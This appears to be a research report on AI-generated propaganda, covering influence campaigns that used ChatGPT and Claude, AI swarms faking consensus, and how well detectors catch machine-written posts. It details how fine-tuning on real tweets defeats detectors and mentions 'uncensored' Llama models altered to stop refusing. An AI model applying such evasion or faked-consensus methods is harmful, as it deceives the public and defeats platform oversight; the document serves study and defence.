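Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown, largely because supply never limited how much misinformation people consumed. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, and most went unnoticed. A small, active group consumes a lot of them, seeking them out because of strong partisanship or distrust of institutions. Language models don't add to this group or give people more time to read. Better writing wouldn't change much either, they argue, because most people rarely come across misinformation. They calculate that the appeal of misinformation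 would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies. It also concerns false content, whereas much of what the IRA posted was opinions and messages of solidarity, which don't compete with the news in the same way. And even if the total amount of attention is fixed, a propagandist can still capture a larger share of it on one subject.

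A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 seems to have done this. In a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and their colleagues at Clemson University followed 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The stories accused him and his wife of extravagant purchases, such as a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), Warren and Linvill explain that hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the team could measure that story's spread by counting posts on X that contained both words. In the week after a story appeared, it averaged about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy.

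That is a large share, though posts mocking or debunking the Cartier story also contain the word "Cartier", and a count of posts doesn't show how many people saw them. More importantly, the campaign achieved that share with 11 stories in a year and a half. It placed each story online and then used social-media influencers to bring it to communities that were likely to believe it. A person could write 11 stories in a week or two, and the hard part was getting the influencers to spread them.

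### Whether exposure changed opinions

Eady and colleagues surveyed the same people about their politics in April 2016 and again just before the election. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 for each of eight issues, including the border wall and tariffs on China. They also placed Trump and Clinton on each scale, and the researchers used the distance between the two candidates to measure perceived polarisation. The researchers then checked whether people with more IRA posts in their timelines had changed their answers more.

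The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and opinions, perceived polarisation or votes. The estimated relationships averaged 0.05 standard deviations for issue positions and 0.06 for polarisation. Compared with no exposure, the exposure people actually had was associated with an estimated difference of −0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

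The study rules out large effects more firmly than moderate ones. For all but one of 18 measures, the researchers could exclude a relationship stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 30 points on an issue measure, that limit would be 6 points, about as much as a single message moved opinions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In addition, about 15 of the 1,496 respondents accounted for most of the exposure in the sample. The heavily exposed respondents were mostly strong Republicans, who had little room to move towards Trump.

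The data are observational, and the researchers don't claim to have measured cause and effect. They also had no data from Facebook or Instagram, where the IRA was also active. Still, the results fit what political scientists have found about ordinary campaign advertising, which rarely changes many votes.

People often respond that the IRA had other aims. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, accept the finding but say the IRA also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which a survey about candidates and policies would mostly miss. Linvill similarly thinks the Storm-1516 campaign tries to change what people talk about, and that policymakers may then mistake the conversation for public opinion. Propaganda could plausibly work this way without persuading anyone, but the 8% figure shows only that the conversation changed, not that any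 policymaker acted on it.

### Many accounts acting together

Schroeder and colleagues argue that evidence about single messages and human-run troll farms may not apply to malicious AI swarms. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and that work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to the responses they get, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. The IRA could do the same things, but it needed staff to write its posts, so its output was limited by how fast they could type.

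The main danger they describe is faked consensus. Suppose a town is arguing about a new bypass, and a resident reads ten posts by real neighbours, four in favour and six against. She concludes that the town is slightly opposed. If a swarm adds ten posts in favour, 14 of the 20 posts she sees, or 70%, support the bypass. She is now wrong about what her neighbours think, even if her own view hasn't changed, and she may stay quiet at the next meeting or gradually adopt the supposed majority's view.

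The effect depends on the reader treating the posts as independent. Ten posts from one operator show only what that operator wants, so they are not good evidence of a town's mood in the way that opinions from twenty different people are. Older bots were often easy to spot because they repeated the same sentences, which a swarm of language-model bots can avoid.

Eady and colleagues' results don't contradict this. They asked people where the candidates stood, not what other Americans believed, so they didn't measure the outcome that faked consensus is supposed to change. Their findings on reach are a bigger problem for the theory. The resident has to see the ten fake posts, and new accounts with no followers rarely appear in anyone's timeline. A swarm would have a better chance in a small local group or under a popular post, where strangers' comments are visible, than across a national platform.

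Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could solve this problem by mapping communities, joining them and testing many versions of a message to see which get a response. Testing could help, because effects in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues varied much more between individual messages than between models. But the responses a swarm can observe are likes and replies, and a message that gets plenty of likes from people who already agree may not persuade anyone else. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harm in conditional terms and don't include a measured example of a swarm changing public opinion.

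### Campaigns that used language models

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse.

Real cases appeared after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that promoted cryptocurrency websites and apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. They found it by searching for the phrase "as an AI language model", which the accounts had posted by mistake when the chatbot refused a request. The accounts averaged fewer than a hundred followers.

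DCWeekly, a Russian-linked news site, offers a rare comparison of a propaganda outlet before and after it adopted AI. Morgan Wack and colleagues, including Linvill and Warren, found that the site began using OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023. Instructions to the model left in published articles revealed its use. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This supports the premises about cost and usable text, but the experiment doesn't show whether the site gained a larger audience.

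Most of the later evidence comes from companies that investigate their own users. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays in one community on one platform) to 6 (content that leads to a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence), according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The table lists operations that used ChatGPT.

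| Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Five state-backed operations (May 2024) | Posts and comments | None above Category 2 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", probably from China (June 2026) | Comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices | Category 1 |
| International Burke Institute, from Russia (August 2026) | Posts promoting a website | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels; lower end of Category 3 |
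| "Dark Clark", from Russia (October 2026) | Reports to the operators' superiors | A public response from a politician; Category 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines", from Iran (October 2026) | Polishing and pitching articles; writing comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little response to the comments |

The ratings for the data-centre campaign and Dark Clark are OpenAI's own, as reported in SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

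Dark Clark reached further than any other operation OpenAI had found, but machine-written posts contributed little to that. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news report followed, and then a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of Bandera's supporters. These events began with a fake email that anyone could have written. The operators also took credit for some events they hadn't caused, so their account of their success isn't reliable.

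The operators of a Russian influence campaign used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to draw official denials (Antoniuk 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But fakes were a minority of the work. The operators also ran a research centre in Latin America whose employees, apparently unaware of the Russian connection, wrote much of its material themselves. The reports the operators wrote with ChatGPT for their superiors helped OpenAI expose the campaign.

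In the Iranian operation, the improvement in the quality of generated text was more useful than the ability to produce endless comments. The operators used ChatGPT to write both batches of social-media comments in English and Persian and long articles under seven invented journalists' names. The comments got few likes, views or replies. The articles appeared in real outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI's investigators didn't measure how many people read the articles, but the articles at least had a potential audience. Linvill told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years earlier to write text that such outlets would publish.

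Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had drawn a similar conclusion from the influence operations of 2024. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI let the operators produce more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, which was distribution. None of the operations relied entirely on machine-written content.

Propagandists have used other companies' models too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations among other misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) describes two of the cases. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to write articles in bulk. Planning and management seem to be as important a use of these models as writing posts.

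Drudge Retort's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts on Fake Videos Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Matryoshka, a Russian state-backed campaign targeting Democrats in the 2026 US midterms, used bots to inflate view counts on fabricated stories. This is a simple form of faked consensus that doesn't require a language model. It also makes view counts a poor measure of how many people a campaign reached.

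### Whether any campaign used a fine-tuned partisan model

None of these campaigns is known to have used a model fine-tuned on partisan posts. The closest case is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was running its own "uncensored" models based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3. Developers usually make uncensored models by altering a model so that it stops refusing requests, which is different from training it to imitate partisans.

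Propagandists may not have needed fine-tuning. By 2025 a few lines of description could give a model a political persona, as Olejnik's experiment showed. The operators OpenAI caught in 2026 disguised their location to use ChatGPT when they could have downloaded an open model, so they evidently valued convenience. Musser noticed the same pattern with faked videos, which remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. He suggests that propagandists respond more when tools become easy to use than when they become more capable.

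But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. OpenAI and Anthropic can see how people use their services, but not how they use a model running on an operator's own computer. The slip that exposed fox8 would also be less likely, because a base model fine-tuned only on political tweets hasn't been trained to identify itself as an AI language model. Even when investigators find the posts, they may not be able to tell from the text which model generated them or what data it was trained on. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly use several models together, so identifying one doesn't rule out the use of others.

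Suppose five campaigns had used such models and investigators had a 10% chance of identifying the model in each. The chance that they would have identified none is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The number of campaigns and the 10% chance are invented, but they show how easily several cases could go unnoticed.

Online propaganda is also becoming harder for outside researchers to study. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) examines a claim that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots. She finds that the evidence doesn't show this and that shrinking access to platform data makes such claims harder to check. The US government has also closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center, as she notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026). Warren's team worked around the restrictions on X by relying mainly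 on counts of posts containing particular words. Those counts were enough to follow a story about Cartier jewellery, but researchers would need the posts themselves to find out whether a fine-tuned model wrote them.

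## Detecting a single machine-written post

A detector may flag a post as "fake" because it found signs that a machine wrote the post, that its claim is false, or that it belongs to a known influence operation. Each needs a different test. The Internet Research Agency's tweets came from an influence operation, but people wrote them and many made no false claim. A program that posts accurate football results produces machine-written text that is neither false nor covert.

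Researchers sometimes blur the distinction between machine-written text and false text. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained the detector in Grover, their fake-news model, to separate machine-written articles from human-written ones, and it did not check facts. According to the paper's NeurIPS review page (2019), the main objection was that the paper risked confusing "fake text" with "fake news". An automatic summary of a basketball game is fake text, but it isn't fake news if the score is right. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors rely mainly on patterns in the wording, not on evidence.

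### FireEye's classifier of troll posts

Rahman and colleagues tried to recognise posts from a known operation. Besides the GPT-2 model that wrote troll posts, they fine-tuned another to distinguish IRA posts from harmless ones. The IRA posts came from Twitter's election archive, and the harmless posts came from verified accounts, which mostly belonged to prominent people and organisations. The classifier separated the groups well on about 66,000 test posts, judging by its area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen post from the target group higher than a randomly chosen post from the other group. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

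The choice of harmless posts made the task easier than it would be in practice. IRA staff posed as ordinary Americans with strong opinions, and such people rarely had verified accounts. The one harmless post that Rahman and colleagues print announces an appearance by FireEye's chief executive on the business channel CNBC. A program can distinguish this post from an angry tweet about immigration by tone alone, without learning anything specific to trolls. The two groups of posts may also have differed in subject, date and use of links. Repeated troll tweets could also have inflated the result, as they could have inflated FireEye's perplexity figures.

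Rahman and colleagues concluded that the classifier should work well on new posts, but their test doesn't show this because the IRA posts for training and testing came from the same archive. The classifier might label a sincere conservative with forty followers as a troll rather than a verified account. A harder test would use harmless posts by ordinary partisans who wrote about the same subjects in the same weeks as the IRA staff. The IRA staff wrote their posts by hand, so the result doesn't show whether a program can recognise machine-written text.

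### Scoring how probable a text is

One way to look for machine authorship is to run a language model over the text and see how well it predicts each token. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, built a visual tool that does this with the smallest GPT-2:

1. The model reads the text up to a given point and computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The tool looks up the token that the author used, and notes its probability and its rank among all the possibilities.
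3. It also computes the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the model was.
4. It repeats this for every token and colours the text by rank: green for the ten likeliest tokens, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for anything less likely.

Entropy is the sum of −p × ln p over all possible next tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each. It is 0 when one token has a probability of 1, and about 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely. Human writers sometimes choose an unlikely word even where the entropy is close to 0, but generators seldom do.

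The method works because most generators, including those that use top-k sampling, avoid unlikely tokens. In Gehrmann and colleagues' samples, human writers used words outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the generators did. A classifier based only on the number of words in each colour had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for one based on which words the texts contained. The samples were small, with 50 articles from each of six sources.

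The colours also helped people. Thirty-five students judged news texts with 54% accuracy without the tool and 72% with it. They all saw the plain texts first and had a short tutorial before the coloured ones, so practice may account for some of the gain.

Short posts are hard for this method, and a formula from Zellers and colleagues shows why. Suppose that a generator samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 96% of the probability, so its text never contains a token from the other 4%. If people chose their words with the same probabilities as the model but without the cut-off, a human text of n tokens would avoid the other 4% by luck with a probability of:

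0.96ⁿ

A human-written article of 300 tokens has about a one in 200,000 chance of containing no unlikely tokens, so their absence would be strong evidence of machine writing. But the same test would mistake 29% of 30-token human posts for machine-written ones, even if the detector had the generator's exact probabilities.

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities a language model assigns to text. A detector that still uses the original model will give a generated post like "The media lied to us" about as low a probability as a real partisan tweet, and may classify it as human writing. Solaiman and colleagues tested a detector that applied a threshold to the total probability the largest GPT-2 model assigned to a text. It was 83% to 85% accurate on samples restricted to the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Accuracy fell to 76% when they fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews but kept the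 original model for detection.

Newer methods refine the scoring. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a text is more probable than versions of it with slightly different wording, as machine-written text tends to be. Binoculars compares the predictions of two open models, so it doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text.

### Training a classifier on labelled examples

The other main method is to give a program many examples of each kind of text and let it find the differences:

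1. Researchers collect human-written and machine-written texts and label each one.
2. A pre-trained language model converts each text into a list of numbers.
3. A small extra layer turns those numbers into a score between 0 (human) and 1 (machine).
4. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the scores closer to the labels.
5. The finished detector flags any new text whose score is above a threshold, often 0.5.

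A simpler detector counts words and pairs of words instead of using a language model. Solaiman and colleagues found that, with unrestricted sampling, it classified 88% of texts correctly when the smallest GPT-2 had written half of them, and 74% when the largest had. When GPT-2 could choose only from the 40 most likely tokens, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%, well above the accuracy of the probability threshold. Restricted sampling removes the strange words that make human readers suspicious, but the narrower vocabulary makes the text easier for a program to recognise.

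A classifier will use any difference between the human and machine examples, even one unrelated to machine authorship. If all the human examples are news reports and all the machine examples are tweets, it will learn to recognise tweets. FireEye's comparison of trolls with verified accounts has the same weakness. To avoid it, careful studies match the two sets by subject and source.

### Whether the generator is the best detector

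Zellers and colleagues trained Grover, a language model in three sizes similar to those of GPT-2, on 120 gigabytes of news. Given a headline, a date and the name of a site, it wrote a matching article. People rated its rewrites of real propaganda slightly more trustworthy than the originals, at 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19.

The team trained several models as detectors on 5,000 machine-written and 5,000 human-written articles, then tested them on 8,000 others. Grover was 92% accurate at telling its own articles from human-written ones. The team reported 73% accuracy for the best other detector, though the team's detailed results show 70% for single articles, and concluded that Grover was the best defence against its own articles.

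| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Middle-sized Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, a model built for analysing text | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText, which uses words and short phrases | 11 million | 63.8% |

Much of the gap between 92% and 70% comes from size, because no other detector tested was as large as the largest Grover. Among models of about 350 million parameters, Grover's lead was 9 to 12 points. Grover was also trained on far more news than GPT-2, although the team gave BERT extra training on news to make the comparison fairer.

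Zellers and colleagues attribute Grover's remaining advantage over BERT to how text is generated. A generator is trained on human text but has to continue its own output, so small errors build up and the text drifts away from normal language. Cutting off unlikely tokens limits the drift but leaves a gap where those tokens would normally appear. A detector that ranks words as the generator does can most easily find the cut-off, while BERT ranks them differently and may miss it.

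OpenAI's results count against the general rule that a detector works best when its underlying model resembles the generator. Solaiman and colleagues built a classifier from RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. RoBERTa processes text in both directions, isn't designed to generate it, and splits words differently from GPT-2. The classifier recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, and RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 detector of the same capacity. How well the underlying model processes text may therefore matter more than its resemblance to the generator. The detector trained on varied samples from the largest GPT-2 scored between 94% and 97% on text from all four model sizes and three sampling methods.

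The disagreement affected decisions about releasing models. Zellers and colleagues argued that developers should publish strong generators so that others could use them as detectors. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publication also enables misuse. If RoBERTa can detect a generator's text, a defender needs only a good supply of that text, not the generator's parameters.

A defender may also have only a few articles from the attacker's model. In another experiment, Zellers and colleagues assumed that the defender had just 16 to 256 articles by the largest Grover and filled out the training set with articles by the middle-sized one. Accuracy was about 78%. With only the articles by the largest Grover, it stayed close to 50%.

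### From long passages to tweets

OpenAI's 95% accuracy figure is for passages of 510 tokens. Solaiman and colleagues found that accuracy passed 90% only at around 100 tokens, or about 70 English words. An ordinary tweet of 280 characters has room for about 50 words, and many are much shorter. Training the detector on passages of varying length improved its accuracy on short texts, but they remained harder to classify than long ones.

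*TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) tested 13 detectors on tweets that bots had actually posted. The researchers found 23 bots that imitated 17 people and whose profiles or code revealed that a program wrote the tweets. They added an equal number of tweets by the people imitated, for a total of 25,572. Detectors that counted words were between 77% and 81% accurate, and the best detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, reached 89.6%.

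That average overstates how well the detectors work on tweets from modern models. Fewer than a third of the bot tweets were known to come from GPT-2. Most of the others came from older methods such as Markov chains, which pick each word based only on the one before it and often produce nonsense. The detectors recognised tweets from the older methods easily and had the most trouble with GPT-2's. A fairly simple network that read tweets letter by letter was better at detecting GPT-2's tweets than the fine-tuned language models were, so the detector with the best overall score wasn't the best against the newest generator.

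Tully and Foster then tried OpenAI's RoBERTa detector on FireEye's imitation troll posts. The detector was over 97% accurate at telling the original GPT-2's output from the web text it was trained on, but accuracy fell to about 78% on output from the version fine-tuned on IRA posts. CTEC had seen a similar decline with Grover. The troll posts were shorter than the original output and different in style, and the experiment can't separate the two effects, though Tully and Foster say that length may explain part of the fall.

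### Modern models fine-tuned on tweets

The most thorough test of fine-tuned models is *When Detection Fails*, by a team at Canada's National Research Council. The researchers began with 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022, a thousand on each of 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned each model on up to 2,000 older tweets about unrelated subjects, which cost between 3 cents and $26. The models produced 505,159 tweets.

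To generate the machine tweets, the base models paraphrased human tweets or wrote ten variations on each. For the comparison with fine-tuned models, GPT-4o summarized the topic and stance of each human tweet, and every model then wrote a new tweet from the summary. This method is closer to how a propagandist would work, and it keeps the topics of the human and machine tweets the same.

The researchers tested detection under two conditions. In the ideal case, they trained a RoBERTa classifier on thousands of tweets from the model it had to detect. In the other, they used four existing detectors without modification, including the commercial service GPTZero. The table shows results for tweets written from a summary by the models fine-tuned on the larger dataset. Guessing would give 50%.

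| Generator | Ideal detector, base model | Ideal detector, fine-tuned | GPTZero, base model | GPTZero, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

No existing detector did better than 61% on any of the fine-tuned models. People also did poorly. In one test, 250 Mechanical Turk workers averaged 61.2% accuracy on tweets from the base GPT-4o and 53.9% on tweets from the fine-tuned version.

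These results partly answer the question that Tully and Foster left open. All the texts were tweets, yet a trained detector recognised the base models' tweets almost perfectly. Shortness alone therefore doesn't prevent detection when the detector has the right training data, and most of the fall in detection must come from fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't fully control for length, because the base models wrote longer tweets than people do.

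The base models also used many more emojis than people did. On a scale where 1 would mean that every machine tweet had more emojis than every human one, the base GPT-4o scored 0.92 and the fine-tuned version 0.05. Fine-tuning also nearly eliminated differences in length, pronouns and contractions. Training on real tweets should have this effect, and it removes the differences that a detector relies on. Solaiman and colleagues point out that if a generator matched human writing perfectly, its text would contain nothing to detect.

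Detection is hardest when a model copies an existing tweet, as was common in CommunityLM. A detector that reads only the text cannot tell the copy from the original, although a search for duplicates could find it.

The smallest model was still the easiest to detect after fine-tuning, at 83.8%. GPT-2 is older and weaker than that model, so a classifier trained on the output of a fine-tuned GPT-2 would probably do at least as well. The lower figures for the other models are more relevant to what an operator could use today.

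The researchers made detection harder by deleting all mentions of other users and all links, because the fine-tuned models produced unrealistic ones that revealed the posts as machine-written. They assumed that a competent operator would add realistic ones separately. A detector might do better against a careless operator than the table suggests.

### Why a related model's output helps only partly

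An operator who fine-tunes a model has no reason to publish it, so a defender can't normally train a detector on its output. The Canadian team tested several substitutes for that output. In the next table, a "sibling" is a model fine-tuned from the same base by the same procedure, but on more or fewer tweets from the same collection.

| Detector's training data | Accuracy on a fine-tuned 1-billion Llama | Accuracy on a fine-tuned GPT-4o |
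|---|---|---|
| Output of the same fine-tuned model | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Output of a sibling | 78.2% | 69.4% |
| Output of the base model | 56.1% | 50.5% |

(The 71.9% comes from a separate experiment, which is why it differs slightly from the 71.6% above.)

The base model's output is almost useless for training a detector to spot the fine-tuned model's posts. The detector presumably learns to rely on emojis, length and polished phrasing, which fine-tuning removes. Output from a sibling model, also fine-tuned on tweets, works much better because the two models share whatever oddities remain after fine-tuning. But each model also has oddities of its own, which a detector trained only on the other's output can't learn.

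*When Detection Fails* concludes that detection isn't feasible with these methods when the exact model is private, even for a defender with a closely related one. The figures for trained classifiers support a milder conclusion. With GPT-4o, training a classifier on a closely related model's output lowers its score by only 2.5 points, and the larger problem is that a classifier trained on the exact model's output still scores just 72%. A stronger reason to doubt detection is that a real defender wouldn't have a closely related model, since making one requires the operator's procedure and training tweets.

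Probability scoring depends even more on having the exact model. On tweets from a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.815 when it used that same model to score them, 0.720 with the base model, and 0.690 with another fine-tuned version of that base. The other fine-tuned version probably did worse than the base because its training had shifted many of the token probabilities used in the score in a slightly different way. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o with the larger training set, every scoring model tested gave an AUC close to 0.5.

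### Detectors published in 2026

Detectors have continued to improve on text from known models. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes detectors trained for particular models or model families. The best detector reached 99.6% token-level accuracy across 21 language models. This matches the Canadian team's near-perfect results with base models, but the researchers produced the machine-written text by prompting and didn't test the detectors on text from fine-tuned models.

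Detectors often become less accurate when conditions change. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, compared trained classifiers with methods that score a text's probability. They found both unreliable when the text came from an unfamiliar generator or subject area, or when its style changed slightly.

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, tested fine-tuned models again, on different data and in two languages. They took replies to political posts on X from the first half of 2023 and had Qwen3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, write what each user might have replied. One version of the model was only prompted with three of the user's earlier replies, and the other was also fine-tuned. A classifier then sorted the replies by source: human, prompted model or fine-tuned model. The table gives F1 scores,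 which fall both when the classifier misses members of a group and when it wrongly adds others. Random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Who wrote the reply | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| The prompted model | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| The fine-tuned model | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The fine-tuned replies were harder to recognise than the prompted ones but not impossible, which agrees with the Canadian results. Münker and colleagues call the classification reliable. That reasonably describes a statistical difference between groups of texts, but a score of 0.64 would be far too low for deciding whether to remove someone's post. The classifier also had the advantage of training on output from the exact models it was tested against. But the dataset had only 1,000 examples per language, and a larger one might give better results.

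In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier detectors learned from unrealistic examples, such as machine paraphrases of human posts. To train their own detector, they had two open-weight models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users. The models received a description of the user and the conversation to join, and in half the cases also received the user's replies in similar conversations. This produced about 264,000 pairs of real and imitation messages in 17 languages.

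The best classifier tested had an AUC of 0.969 on messages of this kind from users outside its training data. Its AUC was 0.920 on messages under 50 characters and 0.990 on those over 150. Imitations were harder to detect when the generator was larger or had access to the user's earlier replies.

The more important test was on tweets from fox8, the cryptocurrency network that apparently used ChatGPT. On single posts, the new classifiers had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for existing detectors. An AUC of 0.72 means that the detector ranks a bot's post above a human's 72% of the time. One of the existing detectors had an AUC of 0.999 on text like its own training data but only 0.620 on fox8.

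Even that may be optimistic, since Trokhymovych and colleagues note that fox8 dates from before text generation reached its current quality and that its self-revealing bots were relatively easy to spot. They also excluded fine-tuned generators because they reasoned that fine-tuning a model to impersonate people takes far more resources and is less likely at scale. The cost would add up for an operator fine-tuning a separate model for each person, but the Canadian team needed at most $26 to fine-tune a model on the general style of tweets, so the exclusion is a significant gap in the test.

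Some developers try to keep up with new generators by constantly retraining their detectors. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a large-scale system retrained this way on text and images from live social media. Its developers acknowledge that it can only react to new generators and may lag behind them. For a privately fine-tuned model, the delay could be indefinite, because someone has to identify some of its posts by other means before the detector can learn from them. Trokhymovych and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew its public tool for recognising machine-written text because it wasn't reliable enough.

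### What a flag is worth when synthetic posts are rare

Most of these studies test detectors on equal numbers of human and machine texts. On a social network the proportions are unknown, and human posts may far outnumber synthetic ones. If a is the detector's accuracy on both kinds of post and s is the share of posts that are synthetic, the share of flagged posts that are really synthetic is:

(s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a))

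Suppose a platform checks a million posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are synthetic. The table compares the Canadian team's ideal detectors for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and the base model, assuming each detector is as accurate on human posts as on machine posts.

| | 71.6% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic posts flagged | 7,160 | 9,990 |
| Human posts wrongly flagged | 281,160 | 990 |
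| All flagged posts | 288,320 | 10,980 |
| Share of flagged posts that are synthetic | 2.5% | 91% |

The weaker detector finds most of the synthetic posts, but people wrote about 39 of every 40 posts it flags. Human posts outnumber synthetic ones 99 to 1 in this example, so a moderate error rate on human posts produces far more false positives than there are synthetic posts.

A platform could raise the threshold so that the detector flags fewer human posts. The detector's error rate on human posts would have to fall from 28.4% to 0.7% for half of the flagged posts to be synthetic, assuming it still caught 7,160 synthetic posts. In practice, raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more synthetic posts. That can be worthwhile for an investigator who needs only a few solid leads, but not for a platform that wants to remove all synthetic posts.

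The same detector is much more useful where synthetic text is common. In the Idaho consultation, 55.3% of the comments came from Weiss's model. If a detector had been 71.6% accurate on the consultation's comments, about 76% of the ones it flagged would have been synthetic. Such a detector can therefore help officials who already suspect that many comments are fake, even though it would be nearly useless on a whole platform.

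Detectors may also produce more false positives for some groups than for others. *When Detection Fails* warns that error rates can be higher for some demographic groups and for people with different language skills. It adds that many people use language models legitimately, for example to write in a language they don't know well. A detector could correctly flag such a post as machine-written even though the person posting it wasn't deceiving anyone.

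For these reasons, Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detector to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any penalty. Zellers and colleagues likewise wanted platforms to scan news articles automatically but keep people involved in the decisions. With the weaker detector in the example, reviewing all 288,320 flagged posts at 30 seconds each would take about 2,400 hours. The reviewers would still have only the text to go on, and the Mechanical Turk workers did little better than chance when judging the text.

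## Detecting accounts and coordinated campaigns

Investigators often judge accounts and networks instead of individual posts because one short post gives them little evidence. The account behind it may have posted hundreds of times, and other accounts may behave just like it. The deception in an influence operation also usually concerns who is speaking, which a single post rarely reveals. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that studying accounts one at a time can hide coordination that comparing them reveals.

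### What counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Platforms ban what they call coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, the term applies when the same people control a network of accounts or pages, false identities are central to the operation, and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The term applies regardless of whether the posts are true or a machine wrote them. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, so a network with a purely commercial aim can now qualify.

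| Case | Coordinated? | False identities? | Machine-written? | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party's volunteers post agreed slogans under their own names | Yes | No | No | No |
| A person uses AI to write in a second language | No | No | Yes | No |
| One operator types the posts of fifty invented people | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

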